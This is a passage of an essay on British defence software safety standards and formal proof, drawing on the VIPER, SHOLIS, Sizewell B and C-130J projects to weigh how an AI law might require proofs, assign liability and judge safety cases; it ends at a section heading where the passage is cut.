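The 1991 standard allowed rigorous arguments while calling them "no substitute" for formal proof. If an AI law allowed them too, "this controller is proved safe" would mean that qualified people had read an argument and found no gap. Rigorous arguments would take far less time than formal proofs, as VIPER's first link suggests, where Cullyer's argument took three weeks and Cohn's formal proof took six months, even though Cohn had Cullyer's outline to start from. Allowing them would also let through mistakes like Cullyer's. The law could reduce the confusion by reserving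 "proved" for machine-checked proofs and requiring another word, perhaps "argued", for the rest.

#### Who answers for an overstated claim

VIPER's designers wrote in 1987 that they had used formal methods to prove the gate-level design correct, but the same paper said that part of the proof was still under construction. The brochures omitted this qualification, and the press went further, with *New Scientist* calling VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip". With the pump, the network's developer might state the claim carefully, the pump maker might shorten it, and a hospital might buy the pump relying on the shortened version.

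If the law does not assign liability, the hospital has to sue under the general law and stay solvent until the hearing, which Charter could not do. If the law holds the developer responsible for the claim that "this controller is proved safe", the claim becomes something like a warranty, and the developer has a reason to control how others repeat it. Liability for injuries alone would not cover claims that have not led to an injury. Nobody had found a fault in VIPER's chips, so a regulator that could act only after an accident would have had no power to correct the claim that VIPER was proved.

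## The SHOLIS helicopter system: what full compliance achieved and where proof stopped

The Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS) is a fairer test of the 1991 standard than VIPER, whose sellers advertised a proof that nobody had finished. The SHOLIS developers finished nearly all of their proofs and counted the faults they found at each stage.

A helicopter can safely take off from a ship or land on it only within certain limits of wind and sea, which depend on the aircraft and the manoeuvre. SHOLIS stores these limits in a database, continually compares the ship's sensor readings with the limits the crew has selected, and gives audible and visual alarms when conditions exceed them. The Ministry of Defence ordered it from PMES, and Praxis Critical Systems began writing the application software as subcontractor in 1993. King, Hammond and colleagues believe it was the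 first project completed under the interim 00-55 (*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, 2000).

A fault in the critical part of the software could lead to the loss of an aircraft, so Praxis developed that part to SIL 4. The rest was built to roughly SIL 3 and ran on the same processor. The requirements contained more than 4,000 statements in English, and the software specification was about 300 pages of English and mathematics. The finished program had 27,000 lines of declarations and statements, plus 74,000 lines of annotations for the analysis tools.

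### One warning, from English to code

The most important safety requirement was that SHOLIS give a warning when, and only when, conditions were outside the selected limits. False alarms mattered because one could keep a helicopter from landing when it needed to.

The team wrote the requirement in the specification language Z. SHOLIS had 14 top-level operations on its stored data, and three of them carried a sensor reading through to an alarm. The safety property was:

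*In* ; *Calc* ; *Out* gives the correct warning

The semicolons mean that the operations happen one after another. Because the property concerns a sequence of operations, it could not be part of any single operation's definition, so the team had to state and prove it separately.

A simplified version with one wind speed and one limit shows how such a proof works. Let *s* be the sensor's reading, *w* the stored wind speed and *m* the limit.

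- *In* checks the reading and stores it, so *w* = *s*.
- *Calc* switches the alarm on if *w* > *m*, and off otherwise.
- *Out* sounds the horn if the alarm is on.

The horn sounds exactly when the alarm is on, the alarm is on exactly when *w* > *m*, and *w* > *m* exactly when *s* > *m*. The argument also requires *m* to stay the same throughout, which is easy to overlook. In Z, an operation can change any value that its definition doesn't constrain, so if the definition of *In* doesn't constrain *m*, *m* can take any value and the proof fails. The SHOLIS provers found four omissions of this kind.

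The programmers then wrote the code in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language that leaves out features such as pointers and recursion to make programs easier to analyse. SPARK annotations are comments that the Ada compiler ignores and the SPARK tools read. For the simplified *Calc*, they might be:

```
procedure Calc;
--# global Wind, Limit, Alarm;
--# derives Alarm from Wind, Limit;
--# post Alarm = (Wind > Limit);
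```

The `global` line lists the variables the procedure uses. The `derives` line specifies that the alarm's new value depends only on the wind and the limit. The `post` line is the Z definition of *Calc* in a different notation.

Suppose the programmer implements this with the statement `Alarm := Wind > Limit`. A tool called the SPARK Examiner substitutes the right-hand side for `Alarm` in the `post` line and produces the verification condition `(Wind > Limit) = (Wind > Limit)`, which is always true. If the programmer had typed `>=` by mistake, the condition would be `(Wind >= Limit) = (Wind > Limit)`. That is false when the wind equals the limit, so the proof would fail and someone would have to investigate.

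Engineers translated the Z into SPARK annotations by hand. King and colleagues acknowledge that this could look like a weak link, but they report that the translation was fairly simple and that very few of the errors they detected came from it. The SPARK tools read only the annotations, so they could not catch a mistranslation from the Z.

### How much the team proved

The Z work consisted of about 150 proofs over 500 pages. All were rigorous arguments, which the 1991 standard allowed, and software helped mainly by expanding abbreviations. Software assisted the code proofs throughout. Of the roughly 9,000 verification conditions, 3,100 concerned the program's functions and safety properties. The other 5,900 concerned run-time errors, such as division by zero or a number too large for its storage space.

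The team proved functional properties of only the SIL 4 code, but ruled out run-time errors in the whole program, because a crash in a minor display page would also have stopped the alarms. The `derives` annotations also helped here, because the tools could use them to check that less critical code did not interfere with critical data.

An automatic tool, the Simplifier, proved 6,800 of the conditions. The engineers proved nearly all the rest with an interactive proof tool. They justified a few informally, either because the condition depended on a hardware device that nobody had formally described or because the code mirrored code they had already proved.

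Proof took about 7% of the project's 19 person-years, or 16 person-months. On this evidence, the standard's level of formality was realistic for a system of this size, at least with Praxis as the supplier, although suppliers had called it unrealistic in 1989.

### What proof found and what testing found

*The Value of Verification* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 1999), an earlier paper on the project, breaks down the faults and the effort by phase. The last column below is the share of faults divided by the share of effort, so a higher number means more faults found for the same effort.

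| Phase | Share of faults found | Share of effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z proof | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Code proof | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Integration test | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Unit test | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Acceptance test | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

Most of the remaining faults were found during design and coding. The 2000 paper, which defines a fault slightly more narrowly, gives a total of 330.

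Z proof found as many faults as unit testing with a tenth of the effort. But all the testing together found 39% of the faults, compared with 21.5% for all the proof, so the project still needed its tests.

The specification alone allows a more direct comparison between proof and test writing. The development team and the separate verification team had both formally reviewed the Z specification before the proofs began. While the provers worked, the verification team went through it systematically to write about 300 pages of system test cases. Over that period, and with similar effort, the provers found 50 faults in it and the test writers found four.

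King and colleagues think the provers did better because they had to understand the Z more deeply. About 70% of the Z proofs were precondition proofs, which check that an operation has a valid result in every situation where it can occur. Suppose an operation raises a setting by one, and the setting's maximum is 10. At 10 the operation has no valid result, so the proof fails and the prover learns that the specification is missing a case.

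The precondition proofs turned up seven missing cases, 11 contradictions and four failures to record the order in which things had to happen. They also led people to ten faults that did not make a proof fail. Six were operations that were consistent but did the wrong thing, and four were the omissions about unchanged values. The people writing the proofs noticed these faults because they had to work out exactly what the Z meant. A developer that used software to write its proofs would still find the contradictions, but it might miss some of the faults that people notice while writing proofs.

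The comparison of 50 with four is also somewhat unfair to testing. The test writers' job was to produce tests, and the four faults exclude any that the team later found by running those tests.

#### How far to trust the figures

King worked at the University of York, but the other three authors worked for Praxis, which sold the SPARK tools and had carried out the project. They state that the project was a commercial development, not an experiment, and that 330 faults from one project are too few to be conclusive.

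The researchers had not analysed how serious the faults were, which probably matters most for the code proofs. Those mostly revealed run-time errors that could occur only in very unlikely circumstances, whereas unit and integration testing found several faults that could have appeared in realistic use. The order of the work also affects the comparison. Z proof was the first verification phase after the reviews, when there were more faults left to find, while code proof began after the team had done much of the unit testing. The researchers checked a few of the faults that unit testing had found and confirmed that code proof should have caught those as well.

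The effort counted for the Z proofs excludes writing the Z specification, because Praxis would have written it anyway. A company that normally writes its specifications in English would have to do both. If the whole specification phase, 5% of the effort, is counted as part of proof, the ratio for Z proof falls from 6.4 to about 2.1. That is close to the ratio for system validation testing and still more than three times the ratio for unit testing. The advantage over unit testing therefore looks fairly robust, but the advantage over system validation testing depends on whether the supplier already uses formal specifications.

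The figures compare phases within one project, so they don't show what SHOLIS would have cost without the mandate. Amey, also of Praxis, considered that SHOLIS had met the standard "without exorbitant cost".

### The people and the tools

Four engineers did all the proofs. Two worked on the Z specification, and one of them joined two others to annotate and prove the code. All four were experienced mathematicians and software engineers who had used formal methods for several years, though only one had used the SPARK proof tools before.

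King and colleagues thought that the Z proofs required significant experience with Z and some familiarity with techniques such as proof by contradiction. Code proof required a good understanding of programming and of ideas such as the loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time a program repeats a loop. Proving the absence of run-time errors was much more accessible, because the tools generated the conditions without extra annotations and proved 84% of them automatically.

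Chapman, one of the four authors, argued that proof takes only the qualifications and experience a safety-critical engineer should have anyway, not a doctorate in mathematics, as is commonly believed. He may be right about what such engineers should know, but the SHOLIS team is poor evidence for his claim because all four provers knew far more than most such engineers do.

Praxis's training courses are better evidence of what a newcomer could learn. Jones and Thomas report that after one day of discrete mathematics and four days on a notation, computer science graduates could read a formal specification and begin to understand it. To learn to write good Z, they had to spend time on a project with experienced people. Praxis later trained two interns at the US National Security Agency to extend Tokeneer, a demonstration system it had built for the agency with formal methods. So newcomers could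 learn the skills, but mostly by working with people who already had them, and few suppliers employed such people in the 1990s.

The tools improved faster than the supply of engineers. Chapman (2016), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*, recalled that the company shared a single workstation and that he sometimes waited a weekend for the prover to finish a large subprogram. Grazebrook (2016), replying from Airbus in the same digest, quoted a later result showing that the tools could prove SHOLIS again from scratch in about 11 minutes on a 2013 machine, leaving 440 conditions for people to deal with instead of 2,200. Grazebrook added that this did not measure how much working software people could produce for a given effort, which was the really time-consuming part.

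Later projects were also much larger. Chapman (2016), in *Industrial Applications of Static Verification*, describes iFACTS, a British air traffic control system of about 250,000 lines of code that entered full service in 2011. The tools proved 98.76% of its 152,000 verification conditions automatically, and engineers supplied extra lemmas for the rest. But these proofs mainly established that the program would not crash, and work on SHOLIS had already shown that this is easier to prove than other properties.

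The ministry therefore demanded in 1991 something that one specialist company could do by 1997 and that machines could do fairly quickly 15 years later. SHOLIS did not settle the doubts about concurrency, because its application software ran as a single process on a single processor. King and colleagues did not believe they could have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system.

### From the wind sensor to the horn

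If a gust pushes the wind over the limit while a helicopter is approaching, several things have to work correctly before the crew hears the alarm, and the proofs cover only some of them.

The reading first passes through a device driver, the software that communicates with the sensor. The drivers had no formal specifications, so the team often described one only as *o* = *f*(*x*), meaning that its output depends on its input in some unstated way. This let the team continue the proofs and made the assumptions about each driver explicit. But a driver that returned half the true wind speed would also fit the description.

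The program then calculates with the reading. SHOLIS stored fractions with fixed precision, so results could be slightly off. If a program keeps one decimal place, a wind of 30.04 knots becomes 30.0 and no longer exceeds a limit of 30. The SPARK proof tools could not handle such rounding precisely. Unit testing found faults in two small but critical calculations of this type, and engineers had to confirm their accuracy by analysing the numbers by hand.

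The middle of the program makes the comparison with the limit, and its formal description was complete. Above it sits the scheduler, which decides when each operation runs. One procedure in the middle had a `post` annotation 315 lines long, and the team estimated that a full one for the scheduler would be at least ten times as long. For the scheduler, they proved only selected properties, including the safety invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. This partial proof still exposed a path through the program that broke one of the invariants. A developer then went to the test installation, pressed a few buttons and put the system into a plainly invalid state.

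The engineers proved the SPARK source, but the processor runs the compiler's output. Praxis used a commercial compiler that had been in service for years, found a bug in its optimiser and switched the optimiser off. To recover the lost speed, the team also turned off the checks that catch errors while a program runs, relying on the proofs that no such errors could occur. The compiler also once allocated memory in a way that was legal in Ada but contrary to the principles of SPARK, so a team member who could read machine code wrote a script to look for other instances.

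A correct warning also has to arrive in time. An in-house tool calculated the maximum number of statements each subprogram could execute and converted it into seconds using a typical execution rate. King and colleagues call the result a crude estimate, and the team supported it with tests of the worst cases they knew of.

Some requirements could not be specified formally. According to Amey, SHOLIS had to tolerate people removing and replacing any of its circuit boards while it was running, and Z could not express this. He reports that some of the few problems that appeared late in the project, during acceptance testing, involved requirements outside the formal model.

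The specification was a larger source of trouble. System validation testing found more faults than any other verification phase, and many of them came from the English requirements or from how the team had expressed those requirements in Z. The code often did exactly what the Z specified. This specification gap remained after two formal reviews and 150 proofs by experts.

The proofs also took the limits as given. Navies establish them in trials with real ships and helicopters, so the SHOLIS team started from a table of measured values. There is no comparable table for how much bad advice from an AI system is too much, and without one a developer cannot write the equivalent of *w* > *m*.

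*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 verified systems, including SHOLIS, and notes that limits of this kind apply to all of them. These limits don't mean that SHOLIS worked badly, and Amey stated in 2004 that nobody had reported an error in sea trials or early use. He did not say how many hours of use that covered, and no plausible number of hours could have confirmed a SIL 4 failure rate.

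### The customer did not read the proofs

The two people who wrote the Z proofs reviewed each other's work. A verification team, independent of the developers but within Praxis, chose a sample of the Z proofs to check and found only typographical errors. It also reviewed the code proofs and the inference rules that engineers had added to the tools. The customer reviewed none of the proofs.

The customer was therefore relying on Praxis's word. The company seems to have deserved that trust, but the buyers of VIPER had relied on similar assurances, and a regulator also has to deal with weaker suppliers.

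An outsider with the SPARK tools could have checked the SHOLIS code proofs fairly easily by running them again. The regulator's staff would still have had to examine what the tools had not proved, such as the added rules and the informally justified conditions. No program could check the 500 pages of Z arguments, so a regulator would have needed people with much the same skills as those who wrote them. An AI law could avoid most of the need for such people by accepting only machine-checked proofs.

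A regulator would still have to judge the specification. A week's course might teach its staff to read one, but two teams with more experience than that had reviewed the SHOLIS specification and missed 50 faults. Staff who only read a developer's specification should expect to miss a good deal too. They would probably learn more by asking for proofs of statements they had chosen themselves, for example that the alarm still works if the crew selects a different limit during a landing. Choosing good statements takes knowledge of the application as well as of logic.

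Regulators have not always wanted this role. Huang and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which regulators seemed sceptical of theorem proving for critical software. Some buyers worried about the consequences of persuading them. Jones and Thomas describe a meeting that Thomas attended at the air traffic company NATS before it awarded the iFACTS contract. Somebody objected that if NATS showed the Civil Aviation Authority formal proofs as safety evidence, the authority might always demand evidence that strong.

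## Sizewell B and the C-130J: proof added afterwards and proof built in

Praxis planned SHOLIS around proof from the start, but few defence suppliers did the same. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) describes two ways of meeting 00-55: using formal methods during development, or analysing the code to see whether it conforms to the design. Andy German, who led a group at the defence technology company QinetiQ that advised the Ministry of Defence on certifying aircraft, reports that suppliers had not widely adopted formal methods. Some aircraft then entering service had begun development in the late 1970s, when tools were scarce and the standard did not exist. Newer ones used off-the-shelf components, for which civil regulators did not require formal methods. Assessors therefore often had to analyse software written without proof in mind.

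Two projects from the 1990s show the difference between adding proof afterwards and building it in. For the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, a British team had to verify a program that an American company had written without a formal specification. For the C-130J transport aircraft, Lockheed chose a form of specification and a programming language that made checking easier. The projects differ in many other ways, so some of the best evidence comes from comparing different pieces of software on the same aircraft.

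### Sizewell B: mathematics from someone else's documents

Sizewell B, in Suffolk, was the first British reactor with a computer-based primary protection system. When readings reach a safety limit, the system drops the control rods to stop the reactor, starts pumps and operates valves. Welbourne writes in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* that such functions are usually not very complex but are numerous enough to fill about 80 logic diagrams.

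Westinghouse, the American supplier, had described the software, which had about 100,000 lines, in a requirements document and a more detailed design document. The regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, decided that the software needed formal verification, and Jones and Thomas date that work from January 1989 to 1993. A minister told Parliament in June 1989 that the protection systems were still at the design and development stage (Hansard), so development had not quite finished when verification began. But the verifiers were a separate team in another country, working from documents they had not written.

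They first translated both documents into mathematics by hand. Suppose a document asks for a shutdown "when the coolant temperature reaches the limit". The translator has to choose between *t* ≥ *m* and *t* > *m*, where *t* is the temperature and *m* the limit. Whoever wrote the sentence would probably know which was right, but a translator has to ask or guess.

The team used MALPAS, a set of static analysis tools that grew out of research at RSRE, the laboratory that designed VIPER. MALPAS works on its own intermediate language, so the team had to write a translator from PL/M-86, the program's main language.

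German describes several kinds of analysis that such tools perform. The simpler kinds trace the order in which statements run and look for variables that the program uses before setting them. Semantic analysis turns each route through a piece of code into a formula. If the code shuts the reactor down when *t* > *m*, the result is:

- When *t* > *m*, shut down.
- When *t* ≤ *m*, do not shut down.

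Compliance analysis, the most rigorous kind, compares the code with a mathematical specification, much as the SPARK tools did on SHOLIS. If the specification contains *t* ≥ *m*, the comparison fails, and someone has to find out whether the document, the translation or the code is wrong.

Jones and Thomas, citing Ward's *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (1993), report that the analysts had to write the specifications of individual components from the bottom up, starting with the code. This is risky, because an analyst who sees *t* > *m* in the code may well write *t* > *m* in the specification. The proof will then succeed whether or not that condition is what the reactor needs. Analysts can find such a mistake only by comparing the component's specification with the translated documents.

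### What the £7 million bought

The analysis team grew to more than 80 people and the project cost £7 million, or about £70 a line. According to German, compliance analysis covers around five lines per person per day. At that rate a program of this size would take 20,000 person-days, or roughly 90 person-years. By contrast, the SHOLIS proofs took 16 person-months for about a quarter as many lines, though they covered full functional behaviour only in the critical part. In a review, Nuclear Electric, the reactor's operator, attributed the high cost largely to the hand translation. It concluded that developers should consider how a system will be reviewed while they are designing it.

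Jones and Thomas record what the analysis cost but not how many faults it found, so we can't tell from their account whether the money made the program safer or mainly gave people confidence in a program that was already sound. That confidence was useful in itself, because the inspectorate would not let the operator use the software without an acceptable safety case, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard's *Sizewell B*).

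Besides the analysis, the inspectorate required document reviews, independent assessment and a demonstration that the machine code matched the source code, according to Welbourne. The reactor also had a secondary protection system that used no computers. Welbourne explains that, because of human error, no one can claim that a single system will fail less often than about once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, however well it is built. A much stricter target therefore requires two different methods of protection. The British Computer Society still thought the software too long and complex to be completely reliable, and suggested upgrading the secondary system, according to The Independent. The inspectorate replied that the society's points raised no new safety issues (Hansard, 1993).

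Canada had already had a similar experience at its Darlington plant. When the work was well advanced, the regulators there asked for much more evidence, including a formal statement of the requirements and an analysis of the code. Welbourne says this took "very great effort". It also gave the designer, the operator and the regulator agreed standards that they could apply to a later reactor in Korea. Some of the effort of adding proof late therefore went into learning how to do it. British nuclear operators also continued to use formal proof. In 2020 the engineering firm Atkins won the job of independently assessing the protection software for Hinkley Point C, in what was to be the largest formal proof yet completed with MALPAS (Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* (2020)).

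German's figures for military aircraft suggest that late analysis is affordable but inefficient. An aircraft has on average about 500,000 lines of safety-critical code, and independent analysis after the code was written cost less than $13 million, under 0.4% of the aircraft's development cost. That is less than $26 a line, but much of the analysis was shallower than a proof. Semantic analysis cost the most relative to the share of anomalies it found, while independent reviewers found about 60% of the anomalies by reading the code.

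Sometimes the assessors could not finish verifying the software, as with the engine-control software of the Chinook Mk2 helicopter. On a pilots' forum, a critic of the ministry disputed its claim that the assessors at Boscombe Down had wanted to verify the software by their own preferred method (*BOI into the 2012 Tornado Collision over the Moray Firth* (2015)).

### The C-130J: a specification in tables

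Lockheed redesigned its Hercules transport aircraft at its own expense to produce the C-130J. The mission computers and their backup units run about 200,000 lines of code to coordinate the aircraft's systems and pass information to the crew. Partway through the design phase, the Ministry of Defence chose the aircraft and asked for extensive static analysis. Lockheed approached several British verification companies and learned about SPARK from one of them, according to *SPARK*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, the company that later sold it. The Ministry's request came early enough to change how Lockheed wrote the code.

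Lockheed had already specified the software in tables, each row giving a range of inputs and the required output. Amey (2002), in *Correctness By Construction*, gives a simplified example, a function that decides whether to ring a bell in the cockpit:

| Alert | Ring the bell? |
|---|---|
| Warning | Yes |
| Caution | Yes |
| Advisory | No |

An engineer who knows nothing about formal logic can see that the table covers every case. Each row also translates directly into a SPARK annotation, so nobody has to interpret a paragraph of English.

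If the programmer writes code for warnings and advisories but forgets cautions, the function returns whatever is already in memory when it is given a caution. Most random values are not zero, and the computer treats anything other than zero as "yes", so the bell nearly always rings, as it should. Testers could run the case many times without seeing it fail. Amey reports that a week of testing did not find a real fault of this type. Engineers found it in 20 minutes after converting the module to SPARK, because the SPARK Examiner reports any result that the program may not have set.

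The Examiner finds this fault by flow analysis, which is much less demanding than proof. Lockheed reported saving 80% of the budget for the most expensive testing that civil certification requires. Chapman writes that Lockheed achieved this with only the most basic flow analysis, and that the proofs came later, in Britain. Chapman also partly credits Lockheed's mature processes and the specification, from which engineers could generate test cases. The saving is therefore evidence for precise specifications and an analysable language, but provides little evidence about the value of proof itself.

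Lockheed also claimed that its code was ten times better than the industry norm for the most critical civil software, that productivity was four times that of comparable earlier programmes, and that development cost half as much as for typical non-critical code. The brochure quotes Lockheed as saying that the process worked with typical developers, without an inordinate amount of extra training. If so, many more suppliers could have learned these skills than could have written the SHOLIS proofs.

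### How good the aircraft evidence is

All these figures come from Lockheed, which was selling the aircraft, or from Praxis, which was selling SPARK. An outsider can't check them without knowing which projects made up the "industry norm". In 2002 Amey reported a tenfold improvement in quality, but in a 2004 address he put it at "one or two orders of magnitude", citing his own earlier article.

The ministry, which had less reason to favour the product, commissioned a third-party assessment because the aircraft contained many safety-critical software systems (Granville and Harrison, 1998). German reports average rates of 4 anomalies per thousand lines for SPARK, 25 for ordinary Ada and between 26 and 167 for C, another widely used language. Only about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications.

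Amey presented the results as errors that had survived civil certification at the highest level. Daniels, who led one of the analysis teams, disagrees in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019). He says most of the code had not yet been through civil verification and the anomalies included spelling mistakes in documents. The worst program, with 500 anomalies per thousand lines, came from a supplier that had never developed safety-critical software before. Daniels had earlier helped develop the SPARK Examiner, as he mentioned in an email exchange, *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats* (2014), so he had no obvious reason to play down evidence in its favour. He accepts that the SPARK program had fewer defects than the average Ada program. But there was only one SPARK program, so the data can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of Lockheed's care.

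The most useful comparison for the cost of proof is between the mission computer and the rest of the aircraft's software. Amey reports that proving the mission computer's SPARK code against Lockheed's tables was cheaper than weaker forms of analysis on the other code. He gives no figures, and he worked for Praxis, but the comparison is at least between software for the same aircraft and customer.

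In about 2009 an engineer named Lusty had to repeat the proofs for a new release of the mission computer's software. The developers were still using Ada but no longer kept to the SPARK subset, so he spent much of his time writing SPARK stand-ins for the real code. He found no functional defects, but he called the work "very labour intensive" and thought that writing the software in SPARK from scratch would have been quicker. Chapman describes a SIL 4 control system whose developers planned to convert their code to SPARK after testing it. The code turned out to have the wrong structure, progress slowed sharply, and the finished system did not meet its requirements.

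According to these accounts, adding proof later costs more, but none of them shows how much more. Lockheed's software was also unusually well suited to formal methods. In a paper reprinted in the Praxis Critical Systems brochure, Croxford of Praxis and Sutton of Lockheed explain that its many functions were independent of one another and simple to describe. They give this as one reason the project avoided the usual difficulty of applying formal methods to large systems.

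### Warranties and unwelcome precedents

If proving software during development is cheaper than proving it afterwards, suppliers might do it without a mandate. Two air traffic systems show why some suppliers did, and why some customers hesitated.

CDIS displayed information to controllers handling aircraft for London's five airports. While bidding for the contract, Praxis wrote a formal specification to work out what the customer, NATS, meant by its requirements, which raised more than 100 questions. With the answers, Praxis felt able to bid for a project that cost more than its annual turnover. It also promised to repair any major fault free of charge for five years. Jones and Thomas explain that an agreed specification lets both sides distinguish errors, which the supplier should fix, from changes of mind, which the customer should pay for.

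Amey reports about 0.75 faults per thousand lines in CDIS, with productivity at least as good as on comparable informal projects. Two academics who studied the project records concluded that formal methods can contribute to very reliable code, but had many reservations. The programmers had derived the code from the specification by informal steps, so the warranty rested on a precise specification, not on a proof of the program.

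A law could use the same incentive by making AI developers pay when their systems depart from a published specification. Developers would then have a reason to write precise specifications, but also to promise very little. Praxis had limited room to do that because NATS had to agree to the CDIS specification, and a regulator would need a similar power to reject specifications that promise too little.

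An objection raised at NATS before the iFACTS contract was that the regulator might demand formal proofs from then on. This was reasonable, because an organisation that volunteers strong evidence may raise the standard for its own next product. NATS awarded the contract anyway, but the concern could matter more where competitors offer weaker evidence. An AI developer that volunteered a proof would take this risk alone, whereas a general requirement would also apply to its competitors.

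### Which kind of software a trained model resembles

A trained AI model has more in common with the Sizewell B program than with Lockheed's. Its developers usually choose a design because it performs well, not because it is easy to analyse, and they do not start from a table of correct outputs. Its analysts are in one respect worse off than the Sizewell B team, who had two documents to translate and could read components that programmers had written for particular purposes. The numbers in a neural network come from training, without a programmer assigning each one a purpose.

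How much this matters depends on what the developer has to prove. Suppose a neural network sets the dose for a medicine pump. If the rule is that no dose may exceed 50 milligrams, the developer can pass the network's output through a dose limiter and prove only that the limiter enforces the rule. People write the limiter line by line and can do so in SPARK. The proof holds whatever dose the network sets.

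A rule might instead require that a higher reading of the drug in the patient's blood never leads the network to choose a higher dose. The limiter can't guarantee this, because it is a property of the network, but the rule is precise enough to specify. If the rule is that the dose must be right for the patient, someone first has to define "right" for every patient, which resembles the translation work at Sizewell B except that there are no documents to work from.

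Developers can therefore build some proof into a product that contains a trained model, provided they decide early which part the proof will cover. SPARK users already make a similar choice. In *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness*, Chapman, Dross and colleagues (2024) describe levels of assurance from the absence of basic defects to full functional correctness, and advise choosing the level that suits the project.

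The timing of the law would also matter. Lockheed learned what the ministry wanted while it could still change its programming language. A developer that learns of a proof requirement after training a model may have to pay a separate team to work out what the model does, or train a new one. The requirement would have to cover updates too, because a developer that designs its first version for proof can lose the benefit in the next release, as happened with the mission computer.

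## The goal-based standard that replaced the mandate, and the return of 00-55

By the early 2000s, the Ministry of Defence was often buying software that already existed, and a requirement to prove software during development does little for such a buyer. In December 2004 the ministry stopped telling suppliers which methods to use and instead required a safety case, under Issue 3 of Def Stan 00-56. Four months later it declared 00-55 obsolete, but it brought the standard back within ten years.

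### Why the ministry changed the rule

In *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards* (2003), McDermid traced the suggestions for changing the standards to industry's experience of using them and to the ministry's own "Standards Breakthrough" process. He cited a 2001 survey of the standards by Frazer-Nash and notes from a workshop that November.

Hamilton emphasised flexibility, above all for systems with bought-in components. A supplier that buys an operating system cannot specify it formally before coding starts, and may never see the code. Under the 1997 text of 00-55, a SIL 4 supplier had to leave such a product out or pay for the kind of reconstruction that Sizewell B needed. Under a goal-based rule, the supplier could offer other evidence, such as the product's record in service, or a small program, itself proved, that blocks dangerous outputs.

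Aligning with civil standards was ministry policy, but it is less clear that this policy prompted the change. By 1999 IEC 61508 had filled much of the gap in international standards that Sainsbury described in 1989, which made a separate military list of methods harder to justify. The current 00-55 still commits the Ministry of Defence to using civil standards where possible and military ones "only as necessary".

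Cost may have contributed to the change, but this is more of an inference. Early studies had found proofs expensive, and the ministry paid for them through the contract price, so it had a motive to drop the mandate. But neither McDermid nor Hamilton mentions cost in summarising the change.

Academics at the University of York, including McDermid, also doubted that following a prescribed process was good evidence of safety. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly observe in *Software Safety Arguments* that under most standards a supplier shows that its software is fit for use mainly by appealing to the standard. This works only if more demanding methods reliably produce safer software. They may do so on average, but a buyer can infer little from that about a particular program. The SHOLIS team attempted everything in the 1991 standard, and its system tests still found many faults in the requirements. McDermid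 was close to the revision, so this criticism probably influenced it, but the ministry is not known to have given it as a reason.

In *Safety Cases*, a later set of lecture slides, Kelly (2011) added that developers know more about their products than regulators do, and that prescriptive rules tend to lose the reasoning behind them. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* places safety cases in the history of British workplace safety law. Until 1974, that law consisted largely of specific instructions that officials wrote after accidents, and it could not keep up with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act replaced these instructions with general goals. This history makes the ministry's decision look less unusual, but does not explain why it came in 2004.

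### What the new standard required

In June 2007 the Ministry of Defence replaced Issue 3, an interim text, with Issue 4, which had clearer wording. The supplier had to identify the hazards, reduce the risks, and present a structured argument that its evidence was enough to show the system was safe.

"Safe" meant that the supplier had reduced each risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the point at which any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The cost could include lost military capability. The remaining risk also had to be acceptable or at least tolerable. The system had to meet any prescriptive safety requirements that applied to it, so 00-56 left room for prescriptive rules from elsewhere even though it was goal-based.

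The standard required the quantity and quality of evidence to match the risk, the complexity of the system and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. Risk here meant the risk without any safeguards. Otherwise, a supplier could argue that its safeguards made the risk small, and then offer little evidence that they worked.

The evidence also had to be diverse, so that an error in one piece would not undermine the whole argument. Cullyer's faulty hand proof of VIPER shows the need for diverse evidence. The supplier had to collect data from the system in service and investigate any that might refute the safety case.

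Issue 4 was weaker on review because it left the appointment of an independent safety auditor to the ministry's "sole discretion". Yet a good auditor was more important under Issue 4, because an auditor has to look for flaws in a free-form argument, which takes more imagination than checking a list of required documents.

### One claim under both rules

Suppose the ministry buys the medicine pump for its field hospitals, and the supplier claims that the software never orders a dose above 50 milligrams.

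Under the 1997 issue of 00-55 at SIL 4, the supplier had to write the limit in formal notation, show that the code met it, run static analysis and tests, and sign a certificate. That issue also called for a software safety case, but the supplier could not use a good argument to avoid the compulsory methods.

Under 00-56 the supplier chooses the methods and has to explain why they are enough. The ministry later commissioned guidance on this, which Menon, Hawkins and colleagues summarise in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*. They divide a software safety argument into four parts. For the pump, these might be:

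- **Validity of the requirements.** Clinicians give their grounds for choosing 50 milligrams, and for whether the hospital may use the pump on children.
- **Satisfaction of the requirements.** The supplier proves that the dose never exceeds 50, or runs the program on every possible request.
- **Traceability.** Records link the danger of an overdose to the limit, and the limit to particular lines of code.
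- **Quality.** The supplier shows that the program has no run-time errors and that the version it tested is the one in the pumps.

Running every possible request is practical for a program this small, and for this claim the result is as conclusive as a proof. A supplier that relied on these tests would still have failed the 1997 standard, which required a formal specification. Under 00-56 the supplier could succeed, but it would need other evidence too, because tests run on a desktop computer could miss a fault in the pump's own processor. It might add a smaller set of tests on the real pump and measure the doses delivered.

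Some uncertainty will remain, for example if nobody has tested the pump in extreme cold. Menon and colleagues call this an assurance deficit and say a supplier may leave one in place if the cost of removing it would far exceed the benefit. They also expect the supplier to look for evidence against its own claim, such as hospital reports of doses that seemed too high.

Suppose a competitor offers five tests and a well-written argument. An auditor applying the 1997 standard could reject this immediately because the formal specification is missing, but a reviewer applying 00-56 has to work out why five tests are not compelling and persuade the supplier. If the two sides could not agree that the risk was acceptable, Issue 4 sent them to an arbitrator both accepted.

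### The missing guidance

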